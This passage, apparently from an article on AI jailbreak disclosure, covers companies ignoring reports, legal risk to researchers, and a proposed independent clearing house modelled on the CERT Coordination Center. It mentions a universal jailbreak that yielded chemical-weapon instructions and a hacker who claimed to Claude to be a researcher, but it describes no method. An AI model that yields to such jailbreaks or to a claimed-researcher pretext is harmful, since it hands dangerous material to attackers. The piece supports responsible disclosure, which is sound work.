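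Companies may not follow up on reports made outside these programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the method and Google does not promise to act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help somebody sue them for negligence.

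Researchers also take a legal risk. Deliberately seeking harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, so a company may close the account of someone who is trying to help. Security programmes often promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, but many exclude jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise covers this work.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally. It also proposes a way to send one report to every company the flaw affects.

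A company could not simply protect everyone who claims to be a researcher, because the hacker in the Mexican case made that claim to Claude. A workable rule would need to depend on conduct. It could require researchers to avoid other people's systems, keep harmful answers private and report what they find promptly. The hacker would have failed the first requirement.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a shared standard, notify every affected developer, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. It would also pay rewards, funded by the developers. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports of AI flaws to that centre's process, though it still depends on companies choosing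 to respond.

A clearing house could have tested Pliny's technique without publishing it, but Pliny might not have used one. The proposed clearing house would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which would be a problem for someone who works under a pseudonym. It would also tell the relevant government bodies at the same time as the developers. Pliny withheld the technique for fear of more model bans, and telling the government could have led to one.
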